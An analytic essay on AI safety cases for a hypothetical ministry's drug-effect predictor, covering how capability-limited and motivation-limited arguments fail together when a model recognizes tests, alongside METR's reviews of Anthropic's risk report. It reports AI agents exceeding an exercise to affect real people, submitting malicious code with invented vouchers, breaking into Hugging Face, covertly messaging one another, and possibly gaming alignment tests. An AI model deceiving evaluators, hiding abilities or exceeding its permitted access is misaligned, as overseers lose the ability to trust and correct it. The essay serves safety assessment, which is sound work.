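If she becomes a better hacker and her chance of success rises above 61 percent, theft becomes her better choice even though her motives haven't changed. If she also dislikes lying and stealing enough to lower the value of the attempt by 4, she stays honest until her chance reaches 83 percent. The company can protect itself with better security, a better job or a more scrupulous employee, and none of these has to be perfect.

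An ideal predictor makes no such comparison, because it doesn't prefer any outcome. Carlsmith thinks AIs without long-term goals or behavior driven by planning could do a lot of useful work. But if training had produced an inner optimizer in the ministry's predictor, the developers would be in the same position as the company, except with an employee whose values they didn't know at all.

### The test that nobody can run safely

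Relying on an AI's motives means giving it a real opportunity to do harm and trusting that it won't. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty of motivation control, because developers can't test that trust both safely and directly. The only fully realistic test is to give the AI the real opportunity, and if it does harm, there may be no second attempt. Developers therefore have to train and test the AI in safe situations and infer what it would do in dangerous ones, a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

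The inference can be reasonable. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had a good chance to. But he knows far more about people like Bob than anyone knows about a new AI. Developers may be unable to judge an AI's behavior even in safe tests, they can't easily see how it reasons, and it may be trying to mislead them. Each more capable system also brings new dangerous situations, which developers again have to handle correctly on the first try.

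To really test whether the predictor slants its estimates, the ministry has to rely on them. It can make this less dangerous by starting with drugs whose side effects are mild and appear quickly, then comparing forecasts with results. This would catch a careless predictor, and perhaps one that slants its estimates too early, but not a deceptively aligned one that waits for a sufficiently important decision.

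Safe tests also become scarcer as AI improves. Carlsmith points out that a superintelligence skilled enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length. This is a particular problem for an oracle, since answering people is all it does.

### When one fault defeats both arguments

Carlsmith recommends pursuing both kinds of control as far as possible, so that each protects people if the other fails. How much protection this adds depends on how often they fail together.

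Suppose assessors give the ministry's capability-limited argument a 0.1 probability of being wrong and its motivation-limited argument a 0.05 probability. The system can steer toward the harm only if both are wrong, meaning that it is both able and inclined. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

Now suppose there is a 0.04 probability that the predictor recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, hiding both a dangerous skill and a dangerous goal. This one fault defeats both arguments. The separate probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.05, but each now includes the shared 0.04. In the other 96 percent of cases, the capability-limited argument fails with probability 0.06/0.96 = 0.0625 and the motivation-limited argument with probability 0.01/0.96 ≈ 0.0104. If these remaining failures are independent, the joint probability is

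0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.041

This is about eight times the earlier figure. When the motivation-limited argument has failed, the capability-limited argument works as a backup less than one time in five, even though it works nine times in ten overall.

An assessor who doesn't know how the failures are related can say only that the probability of both occurring is at most 0.05, the smaller of the two individual probabilities. The assessor therefore can't rely on the second argument to lower that bound.

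Making the shared fault less likely lowers the joint probability far more than strengthening either argument alone. If the developers halved the probability of failures that affect only the capability-limited argument, the joint probability would fall from 0.0406 to 0.0403. Halving the probability of the shared fault would lower it to about 0.021.

None of these figures is below the 0.1 percent threshold, but they give the probability that the system is able and inclined to cause the harm, not the probability that it succeeds. With the shared fault, the developers could still meet the threshold by showing that such a system would cause the harm less than about one time in 41. That would be hard to show for a system that had already deceived its evaluators.

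The same problem can occur within a single argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and sufficient situational awareness, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these. The reviewers praise the clarity of the argument, which avoids the harder task of proving that the model is aligned. But two missing abilities give less protection than they seem to, because a more capable model is likely to gain both at once.

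### What the two arguments tend to share

Recognition of tests is only one fault that can defeat both arguments. Both usually rest on several of the same assumptions:

| Shared assumption | If it is false, the capability-limited argument fails because | The motivation-limited argument fails because |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaves in tests as it does in use | Failed tasks don't show inability | Honest answers don't show the absence of a goal |
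| The ministry uses the version that evaluators tested | Later training may have added skills | Later training may have added a goal |
| Nobody puts the predictor in a scaffold | The scaffold can act on the world | The scaffold pursues a goal |
| The list of harms is complete | Nobody tested for the skill behind the missing harm | Nobody looked for answers slanted toward it |
| The AI that grades the tests is reliable | It may overlook a success | It may overlook a deception |
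| Records of training and access are accurate | The system may have had an unlisted connection | It may have received an unlisted reward |

Guaranteeing accurate records is harder than it sounds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes several lapses, including training on misaligned behavior during a production run, repeated training on transcripts in which an AI pretends to be aligned, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Lapses like these can make a system more inclined and more able to do harm.

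Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing evidence that would fail for different reasons. A list of 32 permitted answers limits the predictor whether or not it recognizes tests, and an audit of the training code for consequence-invariance doesn't depend on how the predictor behaves in tests. Two arguments based on this evidence will share fewer faults than two that infer inability and good motives from the same transcripts. LawZero's theorem could provide further evidence if someone found a way to estimate its two factors.

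Lu and Bengio likewise recommend different kinds of safeguards that are at least partly independent of each other. One is a monitor that receives copies of a system's actions through a one-way channel and reports directly to people. The monitor never queries the system or changes its inputs, so the system has less chance to detect it.

### When to stop relying on inability

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on the judgment of AI advisers. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives a reason for the shift from control to trustworthiness. A control argument assumes that the red team's attacks are at least as good as the AI's own, which is hard to defend once the AI is about as capable as human experts. Carlsmith considers heavy reliance on option control temporary because, beyond that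 point, an AI may find strategies that people couldn't have thought of or can't recognize as it carries them out.

As the capability-limited argument weakens, the motivation-limited argument must become more reliable to keep the joint probability of failure constant. If the ministry wants that probability to stay at 0.005 and the failures are independent, the motivation-limited argument can have a 5 percent chance of being wrong when the capability-limited argument has a 10 percent chance. When the capability-limited argument's chance of being wrong rises to 50 percent, the motivation-limited argument's must fall to 1 percent, and at 95 percent it must fall to about 0.5 percent. The evidence about motives must therefore be strong enough to cut the chance of error about tenfold, while safe tests are getting scarcer and models are getting better at recognizing them.

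An argument from inability can also become outdated quickly. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems at the time seemed "utterly incapable" of unacceptable outcomes in any plausible setting. Two years later, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Inability is one line of argument in that case, but the paper anticipates removing it from any future version.

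Any of these observations should end reliance on inability, at least until evaluators have made the argument again:

- The system completes one of the red team's tasks, or an easier version that was supposed to be beyond it.
- A little extra training or a better scaffold turns consistent failure into occasional success.
- The tests stop registering improvements that are obvious elsewhere.
- The system shows signs of recognizing tests or holding back in them.
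- Someone gives it a new connection, or an organization starts acting on its answers automatically.
- In ordinary use, it does something that evaluators had said it couldn't do.

None of these proves that the system is dangerous. But until evaluators respond, its safety depends on any remaining control measures and its motives. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep watching for such evidence after deployment and to revoke a system's approval if the original case no longer holds.

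### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines these arguments for real systems, chiefly its model Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The part on misalignment makes eight claims:

- **Inability:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1).
- **Motives:** known misalignment should cause little harm (Claim 2), unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely (Claim 3), and unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts should also cause little harm (Claim 4).
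- **Control:** safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment (Claim 5), but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the unknown, pervasive kind (Claim 6).
- **Supporting claims:** Anthropic has considered enough threats (Claim 7), and the risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low (Claim 8).

Claim 3 shows why independence matters. Anthropic supports the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, each weaker than the claim itself. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. A model that hid its goals well might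 undermine both of the stronger lines, because both depend heavily on how models have behaved.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. This one limitation could undermine both Claim 1 and Claim 3.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from its July models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought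 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR thus largely accepted the inability argument and found the others much weaker, so the conclusion that the risk is low depends on the argument most likely to stop holding. There were already signs that it was weakening. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than in its earlier risk assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected increases in capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but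 found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

Evidence about motives isn't improving as clearly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that others could verify or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are a partial exception. She adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game those tests.

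### What carries over to systems that only answer

The models in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) act as agents. In the exercise it examines, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Lu and Bengio describe an agent in the institute's tests that submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

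A predictor that returns only a probability can't do this by itself, and the behavior of a model with so much further training isn't evidence about the motives of a pure predictor.

Listing every affordance is also difficult for non-agentic AI. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to work separately, but they discovered they could leave notes for one another in the service that installed their software. According to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A question-answering system might have a similar channel if its queries share a cache or a log, even if its designers believe it has no memory.

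Monitoring may be harder for a system that only answers questions. The agent in the institute's tests left behind fake accounts and malicious code that investigators could find. If the ministry's predictor gives 2 percent when its honest estimate is 6 percent, this would look like an ordinary mistake, and the ministry might need years of data to notice a pattern. The capability-limited argument is easier to make for escape and sabotage because a predictor has few affordances, but for slanted answers the developers have to rely much more on the motivation-limited argument.

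### Questions for an assessor

1. Which specific harms does the case cover, and has anyone outside the company looked for missing ones?
2. For each harm, does the case depend on inability, control, motives or a combination?
3. Which single fault would defeat more than one of these arguments, and how probable is it?
4. What evidence about the system's motives would still stand if it recognized every test?
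5. How far was the system from the dangerous skill after evaluators had trained it on the task?
6. Who or what acts on the answers, and can that change without a new safety case?
7. Which observations would end the approval, who is looking for them, and can that person switch the system off?
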